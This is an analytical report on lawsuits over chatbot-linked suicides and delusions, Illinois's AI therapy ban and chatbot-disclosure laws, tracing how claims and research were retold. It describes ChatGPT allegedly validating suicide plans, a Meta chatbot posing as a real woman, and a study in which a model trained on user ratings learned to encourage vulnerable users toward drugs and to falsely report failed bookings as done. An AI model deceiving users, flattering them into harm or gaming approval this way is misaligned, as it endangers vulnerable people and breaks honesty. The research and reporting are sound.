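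The Raine lawyers' list of five features doesn't mention that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, although OpenAI has publicly acknowledged this. An unintended failure is probably less useful to a plaintiff than a feature the company chose, since deliberate conduct can justify higher damages. A reporter who relied only on that list would miss one of the better-supported explanations for the harm.

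Lawyers also reuse text from one complaint to the next. In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project asked California's courts to handle eight suits against OpenAI together. Their petition, which accompanies San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), contains the same list of five features, almost word for word. The eight suits' claims about ChatGPT's memory are therefore not independent evidence that it causes harm, and the research evidence on memory is thin.

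People can also restate allegations as facts when they summarise them. After listing the features in the Raine complaint, the law firm Tyson & Mendes stated outright that the AI was "engineered to be an ever-present, never-judgmental friend". The next sentence returned to "allegedly", but a reader who quoted only the statement before it would lose that qualification.

A complaint is no more reliable after a judge lets the case continue. At that stage, the judge generally assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. The evidence comes later, when each side has to hand over documents and witnesses testify under oath.

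### Where the lawsuits stand

The same two groups of lawyers brought the October 2024 suit against Character.AI. They describe it as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. They also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and later took on five more families as clients. Because of the January 2026 settlement, no jury heard evidence on why the chatbot in the Garcia case replied as it did.

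On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition in the OpenAI cases and coordinated 12 suits as proceeding No. 5431. A day earlier, Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) had reported 13. The extra suit is probably one on the lawyers' updated list that Murphy left out because he had no information that they had given proper notice of it. The discrepancy did no harm, and it was easy to resolve because the order names every case.

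Five of the eight suits in the original petition concern people who died, and the plaintiffs in the other three, Irwin, Brooks and Hannah Madden, are alive. Only two suits concern minors, 16-year-old Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

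Some of the petition's claims go beyond the evidence. The lawyers write that ChatGPT and similar chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", but *Characterizing the spiral* found no reported case that establishes this for delusions. The lawyers also argue that the eight cases involve the same product "and even version". That is true only if all versions of GPT-4o count as the same version, and OpenAI's account of events in April 2025 shows how much a single update could change the model's behaviour.

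Coordination may eventually produce better evidence, since the lawyers expect to go through terabytes of electronic records and question company staff and experts. But it slowed the cases at first. Murphy paused all 12 until a coordination judge took over, and the parties could not file motions about the exchange of evidence during the pause. OpenAI had supported coordination, and the Raines had opposed it.

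The newer suits describe different kinds of conversation. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three in October, on behalf of Mariah Hill, Garrett Works and the family of Mathias Habib. Hill and Works say months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

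It isn't clear how much Habib used ChatGPT. In the same press release, his father refers to "a few conversations" over three months and one of the lawyers to "months of philosophical conversations". If he had only a few short chats, safeguards weakening over long conversations is an unlikely explanation, and a fault that appears within one session is more likely. The log should show which description is right. It should also show whether he or ChatGPT first raised the subject, which the count of 32 doesn't.

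In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, reasoning that the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In November, a North Carolina couple's suit against Google moved to federal court in California. They allege that Gemini, on their 13-year-old daughter's school laptop, drew her into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

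Florida filed a consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling settled which court would hear the case. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share the same outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. As evidence, the eight complaints are therefore closer to one complaint than to eight independent ones.

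The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They point to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, its pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say it never fulfilled, and safeguards that users can easily bypass. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Iowa includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

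A state might win a deception case without showing why ChatGPT gave any particular reply. If OpenAI promised more safety than it delivered, the promise could be misleading whether the failures came from sycophancy, a weak filter or the length of the conversation. A victory for the states would therefore be weak evidence for any particular cause, and reporters should not present it as proof that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people dependent.

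### Five accounts of Adam Raine's death

The Raine case has an unusually full public record, including both versions of the complaint and OpenAI's answer (its formal response in court) of 25 November 2025. The table compares these with the early news reports and the kind of entry that the AI Incident Database's guide calls for. Its columns are the four questions that a story about a chatbot harm may answer.

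| Account | What did ChatGPT write? | Why did it write that? | Did it contribute to his death? | What did OpenAI know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early news reports | It discussed methods and validated his plans, according to the complaint | "Deliberate design choices", according to the complaint | His parents say it did | Its systems flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, according to the complaint |
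| Original complaint | Makes the claims above | Makes the claim above | Yes | Makes the claim above |
| Amended complaint | Quotes selected replies | Five features that foster dependency, and two changes to OpenAI's rules | Yes | Its systems tracked his decline, and executives knew the features were dangerous |
| Database entry that follows the guide | Reported replies, worded as allegations | Only what the sources establish | Probably, but worded as an allegation | No speculation about motives |
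| OpenAI's answer | The quotations need context; ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times | He broke the rules of use and bypassed safeguards | No; he had risk factors for years beforehand | Denies responsibility |
| **What all share** | He discussed suicide with ChatGPT | No common explanation | No agreement | No agreement |
| **What could settle it** | The full log | Training records, the dates of model changes, and repeated tests | The full log, medical records and testimony, though perhaps not completely | Review records and sworn testimony from staff |

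The first two rows match because the early reporters relied on the complaint. Bloomberg Law's report carefully attributes each main claim to the complaint but gives readers no second source.

Bloomberg Law also repeated the complaint's claim that OpenAI's systems flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam Raine, while ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. A reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 mentions may include many of the replies in which, OpenAI says, ChatGPT directed him to seek help. Chatbots also tend to write much more than their users. For both reasons, the counts don't show that ChatGPT pushed the subject harder than he did. A more useful count would separate the replies that discouraged suicide from those that encouraged or assisted it, as Moore and colleagues did with their 19 users' logs.

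OpenAI says that the original complaint quoted parts of the chats that need more context, and that it has given the court the transcripts under seal, where the public can't read them. There are good reasons to keep a dead teenager's conversations private, but sealing the transcripts leaves reporters with excerpts that each side chose to help its case.

OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death was briefly hard to check because, as Gizmodo noted, NBC and Bloomberg described it without linking to it before it appeared on the court's website. Gizmodo relied on NBC's account to report that OpenAI says Raine broke its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for purposes related to self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. PC Gamer's headline presented this as OpenAI blaming his death on his misuse of the product. But the part of the answer that Bloomberg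 Law quoted cites his full chat history and earlier suicidal thoughts.

Like the Raines' list of features, OpenAI's list of broken rules serves a legal purpose, because misuse can be a defence in a product liability case. A ban in the terms of use doesn't limit what the model can write. The allegation that Adam Raine bypassed the safeguards is more relevant to how the harm happened. If he gave ChatGPT a false reason for a question and it accepted that reason, the failure was in judging context, and less sycophancy might not have prevented it. The chat log would show what he wrote and how readily ChatGPT accepted it.

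The Raines' lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had ignored the family's most damaging evidence. According to Futurism, he cited incomplete testing of GPT-4o, replies that discouraged Adam from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts, and two changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

In the amended complaint, the lawyers allege that on 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm. Under the new rule, ChatGPT was to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and never "change or quit the conversation", though it was still not to encourage self-harm. On 12 February 2025, they allege, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and asked only for extra care in risky situations. They say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day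 in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

The lawyers' word for the February change, "reprogramming", is imprecise because a new version of the Model Spec doesn't alter a model by itself. To change the model, OpenAI has to retrain it or rewrite its hidden instructions, which it may do before or after publishing the document. Reporters made a similar mistake about OpenAI's usage policy, but the Raines' argument is more plausible because the Model Spec is about how models should behave. Even so, the February change may not have caused the increase in Adam's use, since a boy whose condition was getting worse might have turned to ChatGPT more often under the old rule too.

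It is also unclear whether the old rule was safer. The lawyers treat outright refusal as the protection that OpenAI took away, but GPT-4o mini's evasive answers in McBain's tests suggest that refusals can fail people too. If a legislator accepted the complaint's explanation and required chatbots to refuse all discussion of suicide, the law might prevent some dangerous answers but also leave some people without a referral.

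The full log could help separate the possible mechanisms if someone matched it with OpenAI's records of which model and instructions were in use on each date. If a rule change was responsible, replies at the start of new conversations should have changed soon after OpenAI applied it to the model. If safeguards weakened during long conversations, replies should have worsened within a conversation and improved when he began another, unless memory carried the earlier material over. If the late-March update had an effect, it should appear only in about the last two weeks of his life. All three could have contributed, and only repeated tests on the old models, which would need OpenAI's cooperation, could show how much each mattered.

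Logs can't show why OpenAI changed its rules. The Raines' lawyers allege that the company saw refusals as a threat to engagement, but its staff may have had another reason, such as a belief that a flat refusal is cruel to someone in distress. The best evidence would be internal messages from the time and sworn testimony from the people who wrote the rules.

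## Did a story about a chatbot recommending drugs shape the Illinois ban on AI therapy?

In an experiment, a chatbot told Pedro, a fictional taxi driver recovering from addiction, to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. The cause of this advice is fairly clear because it came from an experiment, whereas nobody can repeat Adam Raine's conversations on the models he used without OpenAI's cooperation. The Pedro story spread, and Illinois officials mentioned it in August 2025 when they announced a law against AI therapy. We can compare each retelling with the experiment, and the bill's official history gives the date of every vote.

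### Training a chatbot on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers train a chatbot to win good ratings from its own users. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already given safety training and that behaved well in nearly all the researchers' tests.

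The researchers trained Llama in rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another company's model, had written the opening situations, each with a user and a problem. It wrote almost 77,000 for therapy alone. In each round, Llama replied, and a second model played the user and rated the reply. The researchers then adjusted Llama towards the replies with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, and used the adjusted model in the next round. They stopped when the ratings no longer rose.

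In the therapy setting, the simulated users badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. The same training produced other faults in other settings. When a booking tool failed, the model told users their tickets were booked, because they couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when told about one. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it played down the drawbacks. It also agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

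At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people would value an uncomfortable truth. So the researchers made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit, with background notes that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the trained model encouraged them to do harmful things and gave nearly everyone else suitable advice.

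A calculation with invented numbers shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate a harmful reply 0.9 and a sound one 0.2, while other users rate a harmful reply 0.1 and a sound one 0.8. The average rating depends on whom the model gives which advice:

- Sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788
- Harmful advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116
- Harmful advice for vulnerable users only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

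The third approach scores slightly higher than the others, and the harmful replies don't lower its ratings because the other 98% of users never see them.

This is better evidence of a mechanism than a chat log, because the researchers could compare the same model before and after the training. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model. Weakening over a long conversation can't explain the therapy results, because each of those conversations contained only one chatbot reply.

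The researchers tested two safeguards. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. It did improve the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and began talking users out of booking at all. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the model trained without any safeguard scored about the same as the original on the public tests.

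The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined ratings with other signals, so the effect could be weaker in a released product. The researchers point out that the best-known earlier cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but most companies disclose too little about their training for a proper comparison. The experiment shows that this kind of training can lead a chatbot to give harmful advice, but it doesn't estimate how often people receive such advice.

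### How the story changed

The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) brought the experiment to a wide audience on 31 May. The article named the paper and explained that Pedro was fictional and that researchers had built the chatbot to please. It also quoted Micah Carroll, one of the two lead researchers, on why most users would never notice the problem. The chatbot recommended the drug only when its "memory" indicated that Pedro depended on its guidance. The article described the mechanism well, though it left out the failed safeguards, and a caption hid the fact that the user was simulated by describing the exchange as one that researchers had with a chatbot.

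Several outlets then retold the story from the Post's article, including Futurism in *Therapy Chatbot Tells Recovering Addict to Have a Little Meth* (2025) and VICE in *AI Chatbots Are Telling People What They Want To Hear*. In August the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which licenses therapists, linked to the Post's article in *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), its announcement of the new law. Popular Science's news story about the law, *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*, also included the example. In September IGPA, a public policy institute at the University of Illinois, published an interview with a law professor, *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*.

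| Version | The user | The chatbot | Why it gave the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated | Llama 3 after retraining | Training on user ratings |
| The Washington Post | Fictional former addict | A therapist built by researchers | Designed to please users |
| Futurism | Fictional former addict | Meta's Llama 3 | Tells users what they want to hear; no mention of retraining |
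| VICE | A recovering addict | Meta's Llama 3 | Trained to please, for the sake of engagement |
| IDFPR | Fictional former addict | An AI-powered therapist | No specific reason; an official blames internet information in general |
| Popular Science | A user posing as an addict | A chatbot acting as a therapist | No specific reason |
| IGPA | Fictional recovering addict | Chatbots in general | Hallucination |

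VICE made the worst factual error. Its article reported that people were asking chatbots whether to go back to methamphetamine and getting "a resounding yes", but this was based on one fictional user, Pedro. Its explanation was nearly right, though, since it blamed training that aims to please users. The state correctly described Pedro as fictional but gave an explanation that doesn't fit the experiment.

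Futurism kept the word "fictional" but attributed the advice to Llama 3 without mentioning that researchers had retrained it. A reader could easily conclude that anyone who downloaded Llama would get such advice and that Meta needed to fix it, although the original model had behaved well in the therapy setting. Futurism also misidentified Hannah Rose Kirk, an Oxford researcher, as a coauthor of the study, when the Post had quoted Kirk about a different paper. The AI Incident Database has a copy of the story with no note about either mistake.

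The change in Popular Science is smaller. "Posing as" suggests that a person tested an existing therapy chatbot, which would be evidence about a product already on sale.

Gerke gave the drug advice as an example of how chatbots "hallucinate", a term that usually means presenting invented information as fact. The model did make false claims, telling Pedro that the drug was what made him good at his job, according to Futurism. But even with better information about methamphetamine, the model would still have been rewarded for encouraging him. Gerke's next point, that chatbots mirror users to keep them engaged, came closer to explaining the advice.

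In the state's announcement, IDFPR's head, Mario Treto Jr., contrasted qualified professionals with "computer programs that pull information from all corners of the internet". He was speaking about AI therapy in general, not about Pedro, but the Pedro example appears in the next paragraph, so readers may well connect the two. The announcement also quoted expert testimony from a 2024 legislative hearing that algorithms are only as good as their training data. That could loosely explain the chatbot's advice to Pedro, since user ratings are also a kind of data. Internet text is a poor explanation, because the original Llama had learned from the same text and did not encourage drug use in the therapy setting.

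### What the Act forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they may not let it make independent treatment decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions, or produce treatment plans that they haven't reviewed and approved. If they record or transcribe a session, they need the client's written consent to use AI for tasks such as notes, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

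IDFPR can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

A company that offered Pedro's chatbot as a therapist in Illinois would break the law regardless of how it had trained the model. So would a company that offered a well-tested therapy chatbot directly to the public, even if it helped people as much as the chatbot in the randomised trial mentioned earlier.

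The Act probably doesn't apply to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT unless the company offers it as therapy. This is arguable because the Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, and a chatbot that comforts a grieving user might seem to do that. But the specific limits on AI conversations apply to licensed professionals, and the Act defines therapeutic communication as taking place in a clinical or professional setting. Gerke similarly reads the Act as barring companies from marketing AI as a therapist but still allowing patients to have therapy-like conversations with ChatGPT.

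The Illinois ban could miss most conversations in which people seek emotional support or companionship from chatbots. The Washington Post reported early results from an Oxford survey of 2,000 UK citizens. More than a third had used a chatbot for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of that group had used a general-purpose chatbot. If people in Illinois behave similarly, a ban on AI therapists would affect only a minority of these users, and some who lose a therapy app may turn to ChatGPT instead.

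The Act also places no limit on training. A company can still reward a general chatbot for users' approval, which caused the harmful advice in the experiment. If the Act was meant to prevent that kind of training, it is poorly suited to doing so. A more suitable law would restrict the use of raw user ratings as a reward, or require companies to test trained models on simulated vulnerable users, since tests with typical users could miss the problem. But the Act's stated purpose is to protect consumers from unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems, and the ban suits that purpose well.

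### Could legislators have read it?

Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), the official history of the bill, shows that both chambers had finished voting before the newspaper article came out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Williams and colleagues publish their experiment |
| 27 January 2025 | Representative Bob Morgan files the bill |
| 12 March | A House committee approves it, 14–0 |
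| 7 April | The House passes it, 105–0 |
| 22 May | The Senate passes an amended version, 56–0 |
| 30 May | The House accepts the Senate's changes, 112–0, with one member voting neither way |
| 31 May | The Washington Post publishes its story |
| 1 August | Governor JB Pritzker signs the bill |
| 4 August | The state's announcement mentions the fictional addict |

The story did not influence the wording either. The bill Morgan introduced in January, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), already reserved therapy for licensed professionals, barred them from letting AI talk therapeutically with clients, and set the maximum fine. Legislators later added the reference to internet-based AI, the ban on detecting emotions, and the consent rule, but they had filed their last amendment by 1 May.

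No legislator can have cited the article in debate before the votes, because it appeared the day after the 30 May vote. The Illinois House of Representatives publishes transcripts of its sessions, including *Transcription Debate* (2025) for 30 May. A legislator could have known about the experiment itself, which had been public for months. To show that the experiment influenced the bill, we would need a mention of the paper in a transcript, in committee testimony or in the sponsors' correspondence.

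The article came out before Pritzker signed the bill, so it could have influenced his decision. But no legislator had voted against the bill, and the legislature could easily have overridden a veto. The story's clearest effect was on how the state presented a law that the legislature had already passed. IDFPR said the law came as "more stories emerge" about the risks of AI therapy, which is a weaker claim than saying the story was a reason for the law.

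These dates rule out only this story's influence. News outlets had widely covered the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death since October 2024, three months before Morgan filed the bill, and the lawsuit may have made legislators more willing to act.

### Licensing, jobs and cost

The records from before 31 May mostly concern who should be allowed to practise therapy. On 22 May, the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers celebrated the Senate vote and called the bill its own initiative (NASW-Illinois, 2025). According to Popular Science, the national association had received a growing number of reports from people who believed their AI therapists were human, a deception that would be a problem even if every reply were sensible.

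Morgan was also worried about AI in health care more broadly. Capitol News Illinois reported in March 2025 that he was sponsoring a second bill, on the use of AI in insurance coverage decisions. When the House gave final approval, he spoke of AI growing "without the necessary guardrails in place", according to NASW-Illinois.

Other supporters emphasised qualifications and money. In the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Representative Barbara Hernandez compared mental health patients to someone with stomach pain who is diagnosed by a person pretending to have medical training, or by a chatbot imitating a doctor. Representative Nabeela Syed accused companies of cutting costs by handing complex care to unlicensed or non-human providers, in a statement from the Illinois House Democrats. Kyle Hillman, the social workers' legislative director,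 told The Center Square that AI could support mental health professionals but couldn't pretend to be one.

When IDFPR announced the law, it said the law would protect patients and also the jobs of "thousands of qualified behavioral health providers." Social workers benefit from a rule that reserves therapy for licensed people, which is a reason to examine their claims about AI carefully but doesn't make them wrong. A state can also revoke a therapist's licence after serious misconduct, which it can't do with a chatbot because chatbots aren't licensed.

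None of these reasons depends on why chatbots write harmful replies. A state can ban unlicensed surgery without knowing which mistakes amateurs make or why. So even if legislators had read the least accurate version of Pedro's story in January, they would probably have passed much the same law. A correct account might have led them to ask what should happen when a general chatbot gives the same advice, which the bill didn't address.

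### Since the law took effect

Gerke said in September 2025 that some apps appeared to have left Illinois already, but doubted that a maximum fine of $10,000 would deter companies. The withdrawals suggest that the Act changed which products people could get. They don't show whether fewer people received harmful advice, which would depend partly on what the apps' former users turned to instead.

Other states have considered similar limits. According to Popular Science, Utah enacted a law earlier in 2025 that allows therapy chatbots but requires them to remind users that they are talking to a machine. According to FastDemocracy's *Regards use of artificial intelligence in therapy services* (2025), Ohio legislators introduced a bill on AI in therapy on 15 October 2025, and the House sent it to its health committee a week later. The news coverage of Pedro was months old by then, so the Ohio sponsors,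 unlike the Illinois sponsors, could have read it before they introduced their bill. The Ohio sponsors' drafting files and testimony would show whether the story, or a wrong explanation of it, influenced the bill's text.

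## Do mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human address the harm?

Utah requires the reminders only for therapy chatbots, but New York and California have required them for companion chatbots, the kind of product Sewell Setzer used.

### What the two laws require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell users clearly, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need to give the opening notice only once a day, and repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues. They can choose their own words. An earlier bill, New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have made them state in large bold capitals that the companion was a computer program and couldn't feel human emotion.

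California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice for adults only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. Companies must do more for users they know are minors, including giving them regular reminders to take a break.

| Law | Who gets a notice | When | What it must convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users | At the start (once a day is enough), then every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human |
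| California, general rule | Users of a chatbot that a reasonable person would take for a human | No set time | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
| California, known minors | Minors, even if nobody would take the chatbot for a human | An initial disclosure at no set time, then every three hours by default | The user is talking to AI; later notices add a suggestion to take a break |

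Reminders every three hours may be too infrequent to reach many users. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for the State Assembly, cites a statistics website's figure of about two hours a day for the average Character.AI user. A teenager who used it that much in one sitting would never see the three-hour reminder. Mondaq points out that New York's law also doesn't define when one interaction ends and the next begins, so it is unclear whether two hours in the morning and two in the evening would trigger a reminder.

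### An idea from the fight against fake accounts

California already had a disclosure law for bots, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A person who discloses the bot is not liable. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), the bill's author was worried about automated accounts that posed as people on social media, spread false news and made causes look more popular than they were. Disclosure suits that problem well because the harm depends on people believing the accounts are human.

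In 2025, trade groups argued that the 2018 law made SB 243's reminders unnecessary. In its July analysis, *SB 243* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the new bill was "not about tricking users into thinking a chatbot is human". Its purpose was to protect people from the effects of intense relationships with chatbots. At that point, the bill required reminders for every user at the start of each interaction and every three hours.

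Amendments on 4 September removed the timed reminders for everyone except known minors and limited the general notice to chatbots that would mislead people. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support, partly because of this change. The rule for adults therefore depends on whether a chatbot would deceive them, although the committee had said deception was not the point. An adult who depends heavily on a companion chatbot but knows it is software may never get a notice.

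The July analysis also attributed sycophancy to training that favours short-term approval. It gave the story of Pedro, the fictional taxi driver, as an example and cited the original paper, but didn't mention that the researchers had retrained the chatbot. So California legislators, unlike those in Illinois, had the story and a roughly correct explanation before their final votes. However, reminding users that a chatbot is not human doesn't make the model less sycophantic. The bill's limits on engagement tactics might have addressed the problem more directly, but the final law omits them.

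### What a reminder is supposed to do

The simplest argument for a reminder is that some users don't know, or forget, that they are talking to a machine. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, instead argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025) that people know a chatbot is an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting, listed the reminders under "Interrupt extended use", which makes them sound more like prompts to take a break.

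It would therefore be unfair to claim that New York's legislators simply assumed users were confused. Still, the notice they chose states a fact that Bores thought users already knew. It can work for those users only by reminding them of that fact or by interrupting the conversation.

### Did the users know?

At least one user apparently didn't know he was talking to a chatbot. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment, died in an accident while travelling to New York to meet "Big Sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. According to OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an AI-generated summary of press reports, the chatbot had presented itself as a real woman and given him a false address. A reminder might have helped him, although the chatbot's own messages would have contradicted it. A ban on chatbots claiming to be human would address the problem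 more directly. California's general rule might not have protected him, because a cognitively impaired man may believe a claim that wouldn't mislead a "reasonable person".

A Belgian man died by suicide in 2023 after weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Both Assembly analyses state that he "eventually came to believe that Eliza was a real person" and cite an article in The Brussels Times, but the article doesn't contain that claim. The Belgian newspaper La Libre reviewed his chat logs, and The Markup (2023) reports that he came to believe Eliza and AI could solve the climate crisis. His widow said he had placed all his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Given these hopes, he probably knew that Eliza was an AI.

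The mistake may have started with loose wording. The same news report says he began to see Eliza as a sentient being, and the line between AI and human interactions blurred until he "couldn't tell the difference". Someone can believe a chatbot is sentient without believing it is human.

This unsupported claim made a reminder look better suited to the Belgian case than it was. But there is little sign that the claim shaped the law. SB 243 already included reminders for all users in March 2025, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025), written that April, cited other cases to explain why the bill was needed. In September, legislators cut back the reminders even though the latest analysis still repeated the claim.

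One of those other cases was Sewell Setzer's. The California analyses quote his messages but don't establish whether he thought a person was writing the replies. The chatbot, "Dany", was named after a character in the television series *Game of Thrones*, so he probably knew she was fictional, though he could have thought a human was playing her.

In the delusion cases, the false belief was often about something other than whether the chatbot was human. Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleges that he came to believe he was Jesus and later that ChatGPT was God, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). A notice that ChatGPT is not human wouldn't contradict either belief. If New York's rule requiring a notice every three hours had applied to Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT, he could have seen as many as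 100 notices, but none would have included a warning that his mathematics was wrong.

The reminder's wording matters for a user who thinks a chatbot is conscious. The chatbots in the 19 users' logs often claimed to be sentient. The earlier New York bill's statement that a companion can't feel human emotion would at least have challenged those claims. The law that New York enacted lets companies leave that statement out.

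A reminder that a chatbot is not human therefore fits Wongbandue's case but not Brooks's or, if the allegations are right, Lines's. These few prominent cases can't show what share of users are confused about what they are talking to.

### Could reminders make things worse?

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue that mandatory reminders could be risky. Their opinion paper, titled "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky" according to The Independent, appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026.

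UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* cites several studies in which people knew that their companions were not human and became strongly attached anyway. It also argues that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or turn their school or workplace against them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports that the researchers are also concerned that users may reveal intimate information without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

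Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminding lonely people that their one source of support isn't a person could distress them. At the extreme, they think a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They point out that a young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish. That case is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a reminder prompted the wish.

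Other research supports their claim that people can become attached to something they know is a machine. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users gave emotional significance to their conversations "despite knowing they are artificial". *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a "dual consciousness", in which people know that a chatbot can't care about them but still feel connected to it. One user wrote that their Replika was an app and that "she does genuinely make me happy". But people who mistake a chatbot for a human are unlikely to appear in such research, because they wouldn't describe themselves as chatbot users.

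Experiments also support the claim about confiding. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* summarises earlier studies in which people who believed they were dealing with a computer were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and more willing to share private information. It notes that distrust of machines may cancel this effect in health care. *Replika in the Metaverse* describes a study of 98 people by Ho and colleagues, in which those who disclosed things to a chatbot benefited as much emotionally and psychologically as those who disclosed them to a human partner.

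These experiments compare people who think they are talking to a machine with people who think they are talking to a human, but the reminders these laws require usually tell people what they already know. The reminders are therefore likely to have smaller effects, which weakens both the legislators' case and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning. If knowing that a chatbot is artificial does little to prevent attachment, reminding people of it may also do little to increase attachment.

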